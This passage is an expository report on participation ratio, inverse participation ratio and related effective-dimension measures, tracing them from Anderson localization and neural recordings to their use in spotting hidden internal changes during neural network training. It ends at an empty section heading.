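# Participation ratio and effective dimensionality as measures of hidden change in neural networks

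## What the measures count and what they are asked to reveal

The participation ratio counts how many parts of a system matter when they matter unequally. The count is ten if ten neurons carry a signal equally, but close to one if a single neuron carries nearly all of it, even though the other nine are still active. Physicists devised the measure for waves, and neuroscientists adopted it for populations of brain cells. Researchers now compute it on artificial neural networks, often at intervals during training, to look for internal changes that the usual training curves miss. Effective dimensionality is the broader term for measures that count the directions a network's activity or weights use, allowing for unequal use.

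### A small network in full

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a weight matrix (a table of adjustable numbers), applies a simple function to every entry of the result and passes the new list on. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a network small enough to describe completely. It adds two whole numbers modulo 97, as on a clock with 97 hours. The input is a list of 194 numbers, all zeros except for two 1s that mark the numbers to add. The network multiplies this list by a weight matrix with 128 rows and 194 columns and squares each entry of the result, which gives one number for each of the 128 neurons in the middle layer. A second matrix turns those into 97 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the number with the highest score.

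The 128 numbers that the middle layer produces for one input form an activation vector, a point in a space with 128 axes. The 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible inputs give a cloud of points, which may be round, flat, or stretched out like a cigar. The covariance matrix, a 128 × 128 table, describes the cloud's shape by recording how strongly each pair of neurons rises and falls together across the inputs. From this matrix one can compute perpendicular directions, called the principal directions, and an eigenvalue for each, which is the variance of the cloud along that direction. A cigar-shaped cloud has one large eigenvalue and many small ones. The list of all the eigenvalues is the covariance spectrum.

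A basis is a set of axes used to describe a vector by its components. Changing the basis changes the components but not the vector. The obvious basis for an activation vector has one axis per neuron, but rotated axes describe the same vector equally well. Similarly, a list of weights indexed by the numbers 0 to 96 can be written in the Fourier basis, as a mixture of waves of different frequencies.

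### Why the curves can stay flat

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, an average penalty for wrong outputs. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Both depend on outputs alone, and *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (2026) points out that they can mislead, because accuracy may level off while the layers are still changing, and the layers may settle long before the loss does.

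The standard example is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to answer new ones correctly only much later. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a small network that did this. The mechanism that eventually let the network generalize formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while training and test loss both stayed flat.

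A network's loss or accuracy can stay flat while its internals change, for several reasons. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function, so a network can move from one to another without changing its loss. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give cases from language models where the components that implement an algorithm change while the algorithm stays the same. Accuracy is even less sensitive than loss because, as Mehendale and Chopra note, it depends only on which score is highest. The scores can therefore change considerably without changing any answer.

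Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that averaging also hides abrupt changes, because networks learn many skills suddenly but at different times, and the sum of those jumps is a smooth curve. They split the loss by individual example and by the direction in which the weights were moving. On a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered only the digit positions, while grouping them by the split curves also recovered carrying. To identify a hidden breakthrough, they find the moment at which each example's split curve bends most sharply, and check whether the average of those moments falls after a fixed time beyond which the ordinary loss curve is flat.

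This report uses the wider term "hidden reorganization" for a change in how a network represents or computes something while the monitored loss or accuracy barely moves. Such a change may still be visible in a loss that nobody monitors. Kangaslahti and colleagues' breakthroughs, for example, appear when the loss is divided finely enough. But a network may also replace one mechanism with an equivalent one without changing any loss.

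Nanda and colleagues could track how their network changed because they had worked out the algorithm it eventually learned and could test earlier checkpoints for parts of it. This took a lot of work for one small network, and they wrote that larger models seem to need measures that do not depend on the task. Barez and colleagues found that nearly all demonstrations of internal early warning still start from a mechanism already understood and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. A dimension count computed directly from a covariance spectrum requires no knowledge of the mechanism, which is much of its appeal.

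### One formula, two objects

The word "participation" attaches to two different objects, and most of the confusion about these measures starts there.

One object is a single vector, and the count is of the components it occupies. Scale the vector v to unit length, so that its squared components add up to 1, and add up the fourth powers:

IPR = v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + … + vₙ⁴

According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is about 1/N for a vector spread evenly over N components and stays of order one as N grows for a vector concentrated on a few. Its reciprocal, the participation number, is easier to interpret. *Localized and delocalized modes on random geometric graphs in 1D* (2025) gives values of 1 for a wave on a single site, N for a wave of equal height everywhere, and 2N/3 for a sine wave, which is nonzero at almost every site but small at some.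 Both quantities measure localization relative to a particular basis. For instance, Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, rewrites each neuron's incoming weights as frequencies before computing the IPR, because weights that solve modular addition are waves, spread across the input numbers but concentrated on a few frequencies.

The other object is a cloud of activation vectors, and the count is of the directions it fills. With λ₁ to λₙ for the covariance eigenvalues,

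PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

This formula measures dimensionality. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) motivates it by noting that if activity varies mainly along D directions, by similar amounts, then D eigenvalues are similar and much larger than the rest, and the formula returns about D. Rotating the axes does not change the eigenvalues, so the result does not depend on the choice of basis.

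1/IPR and PR come from the same formula, which takes a list of non-negative amounts and divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. The result is 1/IPR when the amounts are the squared components of a unit vector, which sum to 1, and PR when they are eigenvalues. Political scientists apply the formula to vote shares to get the "effective number" of parties in a country. If the amounts are converted to shares of their total, the sum of the squared shares is the chance that two random draws land on the same item, and the effective count is one divided by that chance.

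When k amounts each equal c and the rest are zero, the formula gives (kc)² / (kc²) = k. For example, a unit vector with four components of ½ has an IPR of 4 × 1/16 = ¼, so its participation number is 4. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.1) has squared components 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.01, so its participation number is 4.01² / 4.0001, or about 4.02. A cloud with eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.01 has a PR of 4.02 by the same arithmetic. Adding the fifth eigenvalue raises the rank from 4 to 5, because rank counts every nonzero eigenvalue as one. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) say that PR is more popular than rank because it tolerates small eigenvalues.

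*Differential Functionalism* (2026) describes PR as rank with a penalty for uneven eigenvalues. If the r nonzero eigenvalues have mean μ and variance s², then PR = r / (1 + s²/μ²). When the variance is zero, PR equals the rank. In the example, r is 5 and PR is 4.02 because the eigenvalues are uneven.

The two counts share a formula, but either can be high while the other is low. Suppose four neurons always fire in equal amounts, sometimes strongly and sometimes weakly. Every activation vector is a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1) and has a participation number of 4, but the cloud of vectors lies along a line, so its PR is 1. If each input instead drives exactly one of the four neurons, to +1 or −1, with all eight cases equally common, every vector has a participation number of 1. The cloud then spreads evenly along four axes, so its PR is 4.

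Researchers also apply the second formula to weight matrices. A weight matrix has no cloud of points, so they use the squares of its singular values in place of the eigenvalues. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses both versions under the same name.

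### The names in print

Usage varies, so readers have to check the formula in each paper. *Localized and delocalized modes* and *Disorder effects in the Z3 Fock parafermion chain* (2022) use "participation ratio" for the count of a vector's components. *Derivation of the probability distribution function for the local density of states* uses both "inverse participation ratio" and "participation ratio" for the sum of fourth powers, so a small participation ratio there means a widely spread wave. The historical version in *Moments of the inverse participation ratio for the Laplacian* (2015) divides the count by the number of sites, so a vector spread evenly over four of eight sites gets 0.5. *Information Flow in Interaction Networks* (2011) uses absolute values where the others use squares. Its version agrees with theirs in simple cases, such as five equal components, which give 5, but differs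 for (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.1), where it gives 4.19. *Differential Functionalism* calls the eigenvalue formula "effective rank", a name Mehendale and Chopra give to a different quantity, the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's normalized singular values.

The usage from here on is as follows.

| Name | Object | Formula | Value in the example above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse participation ratio (IPR) | one unit-length vector, in a stated basis | sum of fourth powers of the components | 0.25 |
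| Participation number | the same vector | 1 / IPR | 4.02 |
| Participation ratio (PR) | a cloud of activations | squared sum of eigenvalues / sum of squared eigenvalues | 4.02 |

When researchers compute PR from a weight matrix, this report names the matrix. It uses "effective rank" in Mehendale and Chopra's sense. IPR and PR are easy to mix up because a rising IPR means fewer components, while a rising PR means more directions.

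### What a reliable detector would have to do

To reveal hidden change, PR would have to change when the network reorganizes. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) call this property sensitivity and test for it in scores that compare two sets of activations. They deleted principal directions from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with the smallest, and measured how well a simple classifier could still identify a sentence's sentiment from what remained. Centered kernel alignment, a popular similarity score, showed no more change than a different random starting point produces until 97% of the directions were gone. By then the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. PR is a different kind of measure, but it also gives the largest directions the most weight because it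 squares the eigenvalues, so it may miss the same kind of change. The network might rely on the fifth direction, which added only 0.02 to the count above.

A measure can also stay steady while the directions it describes change. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) tracks the directions in weight space along which the loss curves most sharply. Those directions kept rotating under Adam, a common training algorithm, while their inverse participation ratio (IPR) followed a stable trend.

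The detector would also have to stay constant when the network does not reorganize, a property Ding and colleagues call specificity. Another score they tested, a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis, lacked it. By that score, the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in their random initialization were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. For participation measures, the natural check is a negative control, a comparison network that lacks the change of interest. Mehendale and Chopra ran one and found that the IPR of their networks' weights in the Fourier basis rose before generalization, but it also rose in every network that never generalized.

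Both demands require some way of knowing when a reorganization has taken place. Ding and colleagues use a functional test, in which a change matters if it alters what a classifier can decode from the activations or how the model performs on unfamiliar data. This test is hard to apply to hidden reorganization because, by definition, the monitored performance hardly changes. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a reverse-engineered algorithm or the model's behavior on inputs that the training curves do not cover.

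Finally, the reading should not depend on arbitrary choices about the measurement. Any table of activations is a sample, and Chun and colleagues show that the usual estimate of PR changes with the number of inputs and neurons in the table, even when the network is the same. Subtracting each neuron's average across inputs also generally gives a different dimensionality from subtracting each input's average across neurons. The IPR depends on the choice of basis as well. Gromov had a good reason to choose frequencies, because he had written down weights that solve the task and they are periodic, but nobody has such a solution for a large language model.

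## Localization of a vector and its dependence on basis

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) comes from physics, where physicists used it to measure how much of a solid takes part in a vibration. The choice of basis was easy because the atoms were the natural axes. In a perfect crystal, vibrations are waves that run through the whole sample. Glass has no regular lattice, so *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica* (Bell and Dean, 1970) computed its vibrations from models of a random network of atoms. It found that the vibrations mostly extend less far than a crystal's, and that the most localized ones tend to have high frequencies or to lie near the edges of frequency bands.

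The same question applies to electrons in a disordered solid, which are also waves. Wegner's *Inverse participation ratio in 2+ε dimensions* (1980) cites Bell and Dean and calculates how the IPR of an electron wave behaves near the energy that separates localized waves from extended ones. According to *From chaos to many-body localization* (2019), Wegner also distinguished the IPR from the participation ratio in its older sense, the fraction of a solid's atoms that contribute to a wave. A wave spread evenly over 50 atoms has an IPR of 1/50 in a sample of any size, but the fraction of atoms it occupies falls toward zero as the sample grows.

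### Waves trapped by disorder

Impurities in a crystal scatter electrons. In 1958 the physicist Philip Anderson showed that strong enough disorder can keep an electron near one place, because waves that scatter along different paths interfere with one another. Disorder can therefore trap a quantum particle even where a classical one would escape. This effect is called Anderson localization, and *Anderson Transitions* (Evers and Mirlin, 2008) reviews the theory. The intensity of a localized wave falls off exponentially with distance from its center. Localized electrons carry no current, so a material is an insulator if the relevant waves are localized and a metal if they are extended.

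In *Comparative numerical study of Anderson localisation in disordered electron systems*, Schubert, Weiße and colleagues simulate the standard model, in which an electron hops between neighboring sites of a grid with strength t and each site has a random energy from an interval of width W. On a line, any amount of disorder localizes every wave. On a three-dimensional grid, waves in the middle of the energy range stay extended under weak disorder and become localized when W reaches about 16.5t.

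Physicists describe the change with a family of quantities that includes the IPR. If s₁ to s_N are the shares of the wave's intensity at each of the N sites, then

P_q = s₁^q + s₂^q + … + s_N^q

The IPR is P₂, since each share is a squared component. A larger q gives more weight to the wave's peaks.

A block with sides of length L in d dimensions has L^d sites. If a wave covers them evenly, each share is 1/L^d and P_q is L^d × L^(−dq), or L^(−d(q−1)). If the wave occupies a small region, adding sites far away changes nothing. Evers and Mirlin give the scaling in each case, including the transition itself:

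- metal: P_q falls as L^(−d(q−1))
- insulator: P_q stays constant, as L^0
- transition: P_q falls as L^(−D_q(q−1))

At the transition, D_q changes with q, so no single dimension describes the wave. Physicists call such a wave multifractal, because the sites with a given intensity form a fractal whose dimension depends on the intensity. Lindinger and Rodríguez (2017), in *Multifractal finite-size scaling at the Anderson transition in the unitary symmetry class*, explain that the volume of such a wave grows without limit as the sample grows, but the fraction of the sample it occupies shrinks toward zero. For example, Evers and Mirlin, in *Fluctuations of the inverse participation ratio at the Anderson transition*, found a D₂ of about 0.75 in a one-dimensional model at its transition. Doubling the model's size therefore multiplies the participation number by about 1.7. The participation number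 would double in a one-dimensional metal and stay the same in an insulator.

### Why one value is not enough

An IPR of 0.01 means a wave occupies about 100 sites. That could be a localized wave in a sample of a million sites or an extended wave in one of a few hundred. To tell these cases apart, Schubert and colleagues averaged the IPR over 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes, from 8³ to 20³ sites. The IPR fell as the samples grew when W was 10t, but hardly changed when W was 18t.

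A plot of the IPR against disorder strength at a single system size does not reliably show whether there is a localization transition. Ingold, Wobst and colleagues made such plots for a line, a square and a cube in *What do phase space methods tell us about disordered quantum systems?* The IPR rose with disorder in much the same way in all three, although only the cube has a true transition. A researcher with only the line's curve might well have inferred a transition that does not exist. Plots of the IPR against training time at a single network width could mislead in the same way.

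The scaling of the IPR with system size is also less sensitive to conventions than its value. For example, the vibrations of atoms with random masses can be written either as displacements or as displacements weighted by mass. According to *Anderson localization of phonons in dimension d=1,2,3* (2010), this choice should change the value of the IPR but not how it scales.

Even at a fixed size and disorder, the IPR varies from one wave to the next. In Evers and Mirlin's simulations, the distribution of its logarithm shifted but kept its shape as the model grew from 256 to 4,096 sites. Parshin and Schober had concluded from their own simulations that the exponent itself fluctuates, but Evers and Mirlin suspect that Parshin and Schober's samples were too small. Physicists now study such questions with far more data than is usual in network studies. Lindinger and Rodríguez used about four million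 waves, on grids of up to 150³ sites, and took only one wave from each random sample because waves from the same sample are correlated.

A version that takes much less computation uses only two system sizes. *Anderson localisation in spatially structured random graphs* (2026) averages the IPR at N/2 sites and at N sites, subtracts the logarithm of the second average from that of the first, and divides the difference by the logarithm of 2. The result is near 1 for extended waves and near 0 for localized ones.

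### Position as a basis

Rotating a vector preserves the sum of its squared components but not the sum of their fourth powers. Turning (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). The squares still add up to 1, but the IPR falls from 1 to ½. *Dual-Space Invariance as a Universal Criterion for Multifractal Critical States* (2024) gives this as the reason why the IPR of a wave generally differs between position and momentum (the basis of plane waves). Any other measure of unevenness among components, such as the Gini index, also depends on the basis.

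Position is the right basis for a single electron in a disordered solid because physicists want to explain electrical conduction. Current flows through space, so a wave that stays in one place cannot carry it. *Multifractality and its role in anomalous transport in the disordered XXZ spin-chain* (2019) points out that the choice is much less clear with many interacting particles. *Probing Hilbert space fragmentation and the block inverse participation ratio* (2023) gives the example of a row of quantum spins that all point sideways. This state is a single configuration in the basis of sideways spins, so its IPR is 1. If the same state is written in terms of up and down spins, it combines all possible configurations equally. Ten spins have 1,024 such configurations, so the IPR is 1/1,024, the lowest possible value. Both bases describe the spins one at a time, and the IPR formula provides no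 reason to prefer either.

The natural basis can also change as the system does. Ingold and colleagues note that under weak disorder an electron is close to a plane wave that scatters occasionally, so momentum describes it better, while under strong disorder position does. They therefore used a representation that covers both position and momentum, though it blurs details smaller than about √L sites. In this representation the IPR did distinguish the line from the cube. On the line, the wave contracted at intermediate disorder, whereas in the cube it first spread out and then contracted abruptly near the transition. A network might likewise be simple in one basis early in training and in another by the end, and a researcher who followed it in a single basis would miss part of the change.

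### What a network has in place of position

The nonlinearity of a middle layer (the simple function that the layer applies to every entry) acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the layer's inputs, applying the function and rotating the result back would generally give a different answer from applying the function directly. The neuron axes are therefore part of how the network computes, not just a way of writing down its activations, and in this respect neurons resemble the sites of a solid. This is a good reason to measure localization over neurons, but what the network has learned may not be localized there.

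In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the residual stream is a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to through weight matrices. The stream has no preferred basis, because rotating it and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's outputs the same, provided that the normalization steps between layers treat all coordinates alike. A suitable rotation takes any unit vector to any other, so the inverse participation ratio (IPR) of a given residual vector with N coordinates could be anything from 1/N to 1 without changing the model's behavior. The participation ratio (PR) of a cloud of activations does not change under such rotations.

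In practice the symmetry is imperfect. Adam, the training algorithm, scales the update to each weight separately, which can favor the coordinates in which the weights are stored. A high IPR in those coordinates would then be worth explaining, but the cause might be Adam rather than anything the model has learned.

It is also harder to measure how the IPR changes with size in a neural network, because a trained network has a fixed width. A researcher can train another network at twice the width and compare the two, as physicists compare systems of N/2 and N sites. However, the wider network may learn a different solution, whereas a larger block of a disordered solid is still the same material. If the IPR of the activations is lower in the wider network, the same features may involve more neurons, or the network may have learned new features. Developers release some language models in several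 sizes, but these often also differ in depth and training data.

### The baseline for a random vector

Before calling a vector localized, one needs to know what a structureless vector would give. It is tempting to use 1/N, the value for a perfectly even vector, but random vectors are not even. Suppose the N components are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared component is then 1, and the average fourth power is 3. Scaling the vector to unit length divides the squares by about N and the fourth powers by about N², so

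IPR ≈ N × 3/N² = 3/N

A vector of N random numbers has a participation number of about N/3. With 300 components, the participation number is about 100, even though nothing sets any 100 of them apart from the rest.

Beltukov and Parshin (2011), in *Sparse random matrices and vibrational spectra of amorphous solids*, derive the same result for a random unit vector and use it to interpret vibrations in glass. In their random model with 10,000 sites, most vibrations occupied between 20 and 30 percent of the sites, slightly less than the third expected for a random vector. They classify these vibrations as extended because the fraction did not depend on the size of the model.

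The baseline also depends on what counts as a component. An atom can move in three directions, and some researchers add the squares of its three displacements before they compute the IPR. Beltukov and Parshin show that a random vibration then occupies 60 percent of the atoms instead of a third, close to the result from simulations of one model glass. Anyone who combines several network weights into one number makes a similar choice.

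The IPR of a random vector also depends on the distribution from which its components are drawn. Many programs draw a network's initial weights uniformly from an interval around zero, which gives an IPR of about 1.8/N. The IPR also varies from vector to vector. For Gaussian vectors with 97 components, the average is about 0.031 and the standard deviation about 0.005.

### A cosine over 97 tokens

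A neuron in a network that adds numbers modulo 97 has one incoming weight for each of the 97 values an input number can take. Each value is a token (a unit of input with its own axis). In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23 and found that every neuron's weights follow a cosine of a single frequency almost exactly.

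Over whole cycles, the average of a squared cosine is ½ and the average of its fourth power is ⅜. For a cosine over 97 tokens, this gives

IPR = (97 × ⅜) / (97 × ½)² = 1.5/97 ≈ 0.015

The participation number is about 65, twice that of a Gaussian random vector. In the token basis, the neuron that has learned the task looks more spread out than noise. If its weights began as uniform random draws, their IPR would have fallen from about 0.019 to 0.015 over training, a change that is easy to overlook.

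In the complex Fourier basis, by contrast, a cosine is localized. It is the sum of two complex waves, one for the frequency and one for its negative, and each has half of the squared length. The IPR is therefore ¼ + ¼ = ½, wherever the peaks of the cosine fall. Ingold et al. give the same two values for an electron on L sites, 1.5/L in position and ½ in momentum. With separate sine and cosine axes, the IPR is between ½ and 1, depending on where the peaks fall. He et al. combine the sine and cosine coefficients of each frequency into one magnitude, so a pure wave has only one component and its IPR is 1.

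| Components | One token only | One cosine | Random Gaussian vector, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 tokens | 1 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 97 complex frequencies | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 49 frequencies, sine and cosine combined | 0.02 | 1 | 0.04 |

This task allows a version of the physicists' scaling test, with the modulus as the system size. He and colleagues report that their findings hold for other moduli as long as the network is wide enough. For a pure cosine, raising the modulus from 23 to 97 lowers the IPR over tokens from 0.065 to 0.015, while the IPR over complex frequencies stays at ½. By the standard physicists use for electrons, the same weights are extended over tokens and localized over frequencies.

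The token basis was a reasonable choice because the network receives each number on its own axis, which makes tokens at least as natural a basis as neurons. Someone without Gromov's knowledge of the solution might still have noticed the waves by plotting the weights against the numbers 0 to 96, but only because the task supplies the order. The network's inputs do not encode that 5 comes between 4 and 6. If one shuffled the labels before computing the Fourier transform, the cosine would look much like noise in that basis too. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of words and word fragments, and nobody knows of an order for them that would turn the model's weights into waves.

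### Searching for the right basis

If the right basis is unknown, a researcher can try several. *A Basis-Dependent Kernel for Learning Quantum Phases of Matter* (2026) computes the IPR of a quantum state in a set of bases chosen on physical grounds and keeps all the values as a profile. For a network, the closest equivalent would be a short list of bases chosen in advance, such as neurons, tokens and frequencies.

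Such a profile is informative because random vectors look alike in almost every basis, as *Probing Hilbert space fragmentation and the block inverse participation ratio* and *Multifractality and its role in anomalous transport in the disordered XXZ spin-chain* note. A clear departure from the random value, in either direction, is therefore a sign of structure. The cosine's IPR of 0.015 over tokens is such a departure, since Gaussian noise would give about twice as much. But this value does not identify the structure, because a vector of random plus and minus ones has an even lower IPR, 1/97, and a vector of uniform random numbers has an IPR close to the cosine's.

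Testing a short list of fixed bases is unlikely to make a random vector look strongly localized. The chance that a random vector with 97 components has an IPR of ½ or more in a given basis is below one in a trillion. However, if a researcher tries 20 unrelated bases on one random vector, the highest IPR will typically be around 0.04, a third above the average, and reporting only that basis would make noise look like mild localization. The number of attempts grows quickly when the search also covers layers and checkpoints.

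Fitting the basis to the vectors is much riskier, because any vector has an IPR of 1 in a basis that includes its own direction as an axis. A single basis can do this for up to N mutually perpendicular vectors. For this reason, *Multifractality and its role in anomalous transport in the disordered XXZ spin-chain* rules out a system's own eigenstates as the basis for studying them. A weight matrix's singular vectors would likewise each have an IPR of 1 in the basis they form, so the measurement would be uninformative.

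The worst basis for studying hidden reorganization is one fitted to the final checkpoint and then applied to earlier ones. Suppose a neuron's weight vector turns steadily through 90 degrees during training, and the researcher uses its final direction as one of the axes. Halfway through the turn, half of the vector's squared length lies along that axis, so its IPR is at least ¼. By the end, its IPR is 1. Any vector that drifts from one direction to another would produce this rise, even in a network that only memorized its training data, but the curve looks like structure gradually forming, perhaps while the loss is flat.

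One safeguard is to run the same search on random vectors and on a negative control, refitting the basis each time. Another is to fit the basis on some neurons and measure the IPR on the rest. In He and colleagues' network, the 512 neurons share only 11 frequencies, so a basis fitted to half of them should also concentrate the weights of the other half, unless it merely captured quirks of individual neurons. Neither safeguard shows what function the localization serves, since it also developed in Mehendale and Chopra's negative controls, where the basis needed no fitting.

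## Effective dimension of a set of activations

The participation ratio (PR) of a cloud of activations is independent of the basis and requires no threshold. Another common measure of dimension counts the principal directions needed to reach some share of the variance, such as 95 percent, but the share is arbitrary. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) suggests PR for this reason.

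### What neuroscientists wanted to explain

A brain's response to the same stimulus varies. Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked how to tell whether this variation comes from outside a circuit or from the circuit itself. They simulated 1,000 neurons with random connections. If the connections are strong enough, such a network stays active without input. Its activity is chaotic, meaning it never repeats and depends sensitively on how it started. Over time, the 1,000 firing rates trace a path through a space with one axis per neuron.

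They used PR, under the name N_eff, to count the directions the path occupied. The count was only about 2 percent of the number of neurons, even with strong connections, and it grew roughly in proportion to network size. They took the low count as a sign that the fluctuations were deterministic. A similar network driven by random noise gave such low counts only when its connections were almost strong enough for chaos. A strong rhythmic input suppressed the chaos and left a path close to a circle, with about two dimensions. Later papers on PR also cite a 2010 conference paper by the same three researchers.

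Neuroscientists repeatedly found that a few principal directions captured most of the activity of dozens or hundreds of neurons. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, asked whether the brain or the experiment was responsible. They analyzed recordings from two monkeys reaching for eight targets. The PR was 7.1 for 109 neurons in one monkey and 4.6 for 42 neurons in the other.

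Their explanation starts from the fact that neural activity changes smoothly. In the first monkey, the pattern of activity stayed similar for about 126 milliseconds, and a reach lasted about 600. The pattern also stayed similar across reaches whose directions differed by less than about 1.82 radians, out of 2π for the full circle. Gao and colleagues multiply the two ratios, with a constant of 2/π from their theory:

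(2/π) × (600/126) × (2π/1.82) ≈ 10.5

They prove that PR cannot exceed this number or the number of recorded neurons. The first monkey's PR of 7.1 is close to the first limit, 10.5, and far below the second, 109, so the simplicity of the task and the smoothness of the activity are enough to explain it. The theory predicts that recording more neurons during the same task would barely raise PR. They could not add neurons, so they discarded some instead, and PR hardly changed when they dropped two thirds of the first monkey's neurons. PR fell when they analyzed shorter stretches of each reach.

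A PR close to the limit is therefore weak evidence of special organization. Gao and colleagues show that a random smooth surface, with no other structure, also reaches the limit. A PR far below both the limit and the number of neurons would be more interesting, because something in the circuit would have to be limiting it. They give the example of a circuit that amplifies a few patterns of activity and damps all the others.

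In *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026) come to a similar conclusion using simulated networks. A reaching movement lasts only about ten times as long as neural activity takes to change, and their theory predicts a low PR for many kinds of network over that time. Simulated neurons with random connections match the motor-cortex data. A low PR in recordings this short therefore cannot distinguish organized wiring from random wiring, although it had seemed to show that the brain's wiring is specially organized.

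PR can still be informative. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2024) derives the PR of large chaotic networks from their connections. In its model, the activity of single neurons depends only on the overall strength of the connections, while PR also depends on how many independent patterns make up the wiring. Two networks can therefore look the same neuron by neuron but differ in PR, which is the kind of difference a detector of hidden reorganization should pick up.

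Researchers can run as many inputs as they like through an artificial network, so recording time is rarely a problem, but the choice of inputs still limits PR. Gao and colleagues note that the activity patterns for P stimuli cannot have a PR above P, and similar stimuli may give a PR far below that. If a researcher runs a language model on a thousand versions of the same question, a low PR may reflect the questions more than the model. Comparisons between checkpoints should at least use the same inputs.

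### How much of the variance PR covers

According to Gao and colleagues, PR corresponds to the number of directions needed to explain about 80 percent of the variance for a wide variety of uneven spectra. The exact share depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. If all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, PR is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and that many directions explain all the variance. In a long list where each eigenvalue is 1 percent smaller than the one before, PR is 199 and the top 199 directions explain 86 percent.

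The rule fails when the eigenvalues fall slowly. For the eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3, down to 1/1,000, PR is 34, but the top 34 directions hold only 55 percent of the variance. The actual share is easy to check from the eigenvalues already used to compute PR.

### A family of effective counts

PR is one member of a family. Let p₁ to pₙ be the eigenvalues' shares of the total variance. The effective count of order q is

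D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Ecologists call these counts Hill numbers and use them to measure species diversity. Their logarithms are the Rényi entropies of information theory. The sum in brackets is the P_q that physicists compute for a wave, with shares of variance in place of shares of intensity.

Take the eigenvalues (4, 1, 1, 1, 1), whose shares are ½ and four times ⅛.

- At order 0 every nonzero share counts as one, so the result is the rank, 5.
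- The formula is undefined at order 1, but as q approaches 1 it approaches the exponential of the entropy. The entropy is ½ ln 2 + 4 × ⅛ ln 8 = ln 4, so the count is 4.
- Order 2 is PR: 1 / (¼ + 4 × 1/64) = 3.2.
- As q grows without limit, only the largest share matters, and the count approaches 1 / ½ = 2.

The count stays the same or falls as the order rises. Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026), in *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, use the same family to describe how a network's middle layer responds to small changes in its input. The highest possible PR grows with the size of the network, so a PR of 10 is nearly the maximum for a layer of 12 neurons but a small fraction of it for a layer of 1,000. Their measures avoid this problem by running from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete concentration, whatever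 the size.

Several orders together can distinguish spectra that have the same PR. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* gives the example of (7, 7, 1), which describes a pancake-shaped cloud, and (9, 3, 3), which describes a cigar-shaped one.

| Order | (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (7, 7, 1) | (9, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rank) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 (exponential of entropy) | 4 | 2.44 | 2.59 |
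| 2 (PR) | 3.2 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Infinity | 2 | 2.14 | 1.67 |

If training turned the pancake into the cigar, PR could stay constant, even though the order-infinity count would fall by about a fifth.

### Eigenvalues or singular values

Two papers can also get different results with the same order if one uses covariance eigenvalues and the other uses singular values. Suppose each row of a table lists the activations for one input, with each neuron's average subtracted. The squares of the table's singular values are proportional to the covariance eigenvalues, so eigenvalues of (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) correspond to singular values in the proportions (2, 1, 1, 1, 1).

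Effective rank in Mehendale and Chopra's sense applies the order-1 formula to the singular values instead of the eigenvalues. One share is now ⅓ and the other four are ⅙ each, which gives an entropy of ⅓ ln 3 + ⅔ ln 6 ≈ 1.56 and an effective rank of about 4.76, compared with 4 for the eigenvalues. The result is higher because taking square roots makes the shares more even.

Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Here it is 8/4 = 2, the same as the count of order infinity on the eigenvalues. It depends only on the largest direction's share of the variance. The same set of activations can have an effective rank of 4.76, a PR of 3.2 and a stable rank of 2, so values from papers that use different conventions are not directly comparable.

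Some papers report a fraction instead of a count. Clark and colleagues use "effective rank" for a participation ratio of connection strengths, expressed as a fraction of the network's size. They also report a participation ratio of 0.18 for the wiring of a fruit fly's central brain, compared with 0.5 for random wiring. The fly's network has 18,028 neurons, so 0.18 corresponds to about 3,200 dimensions.

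### Heavy tails

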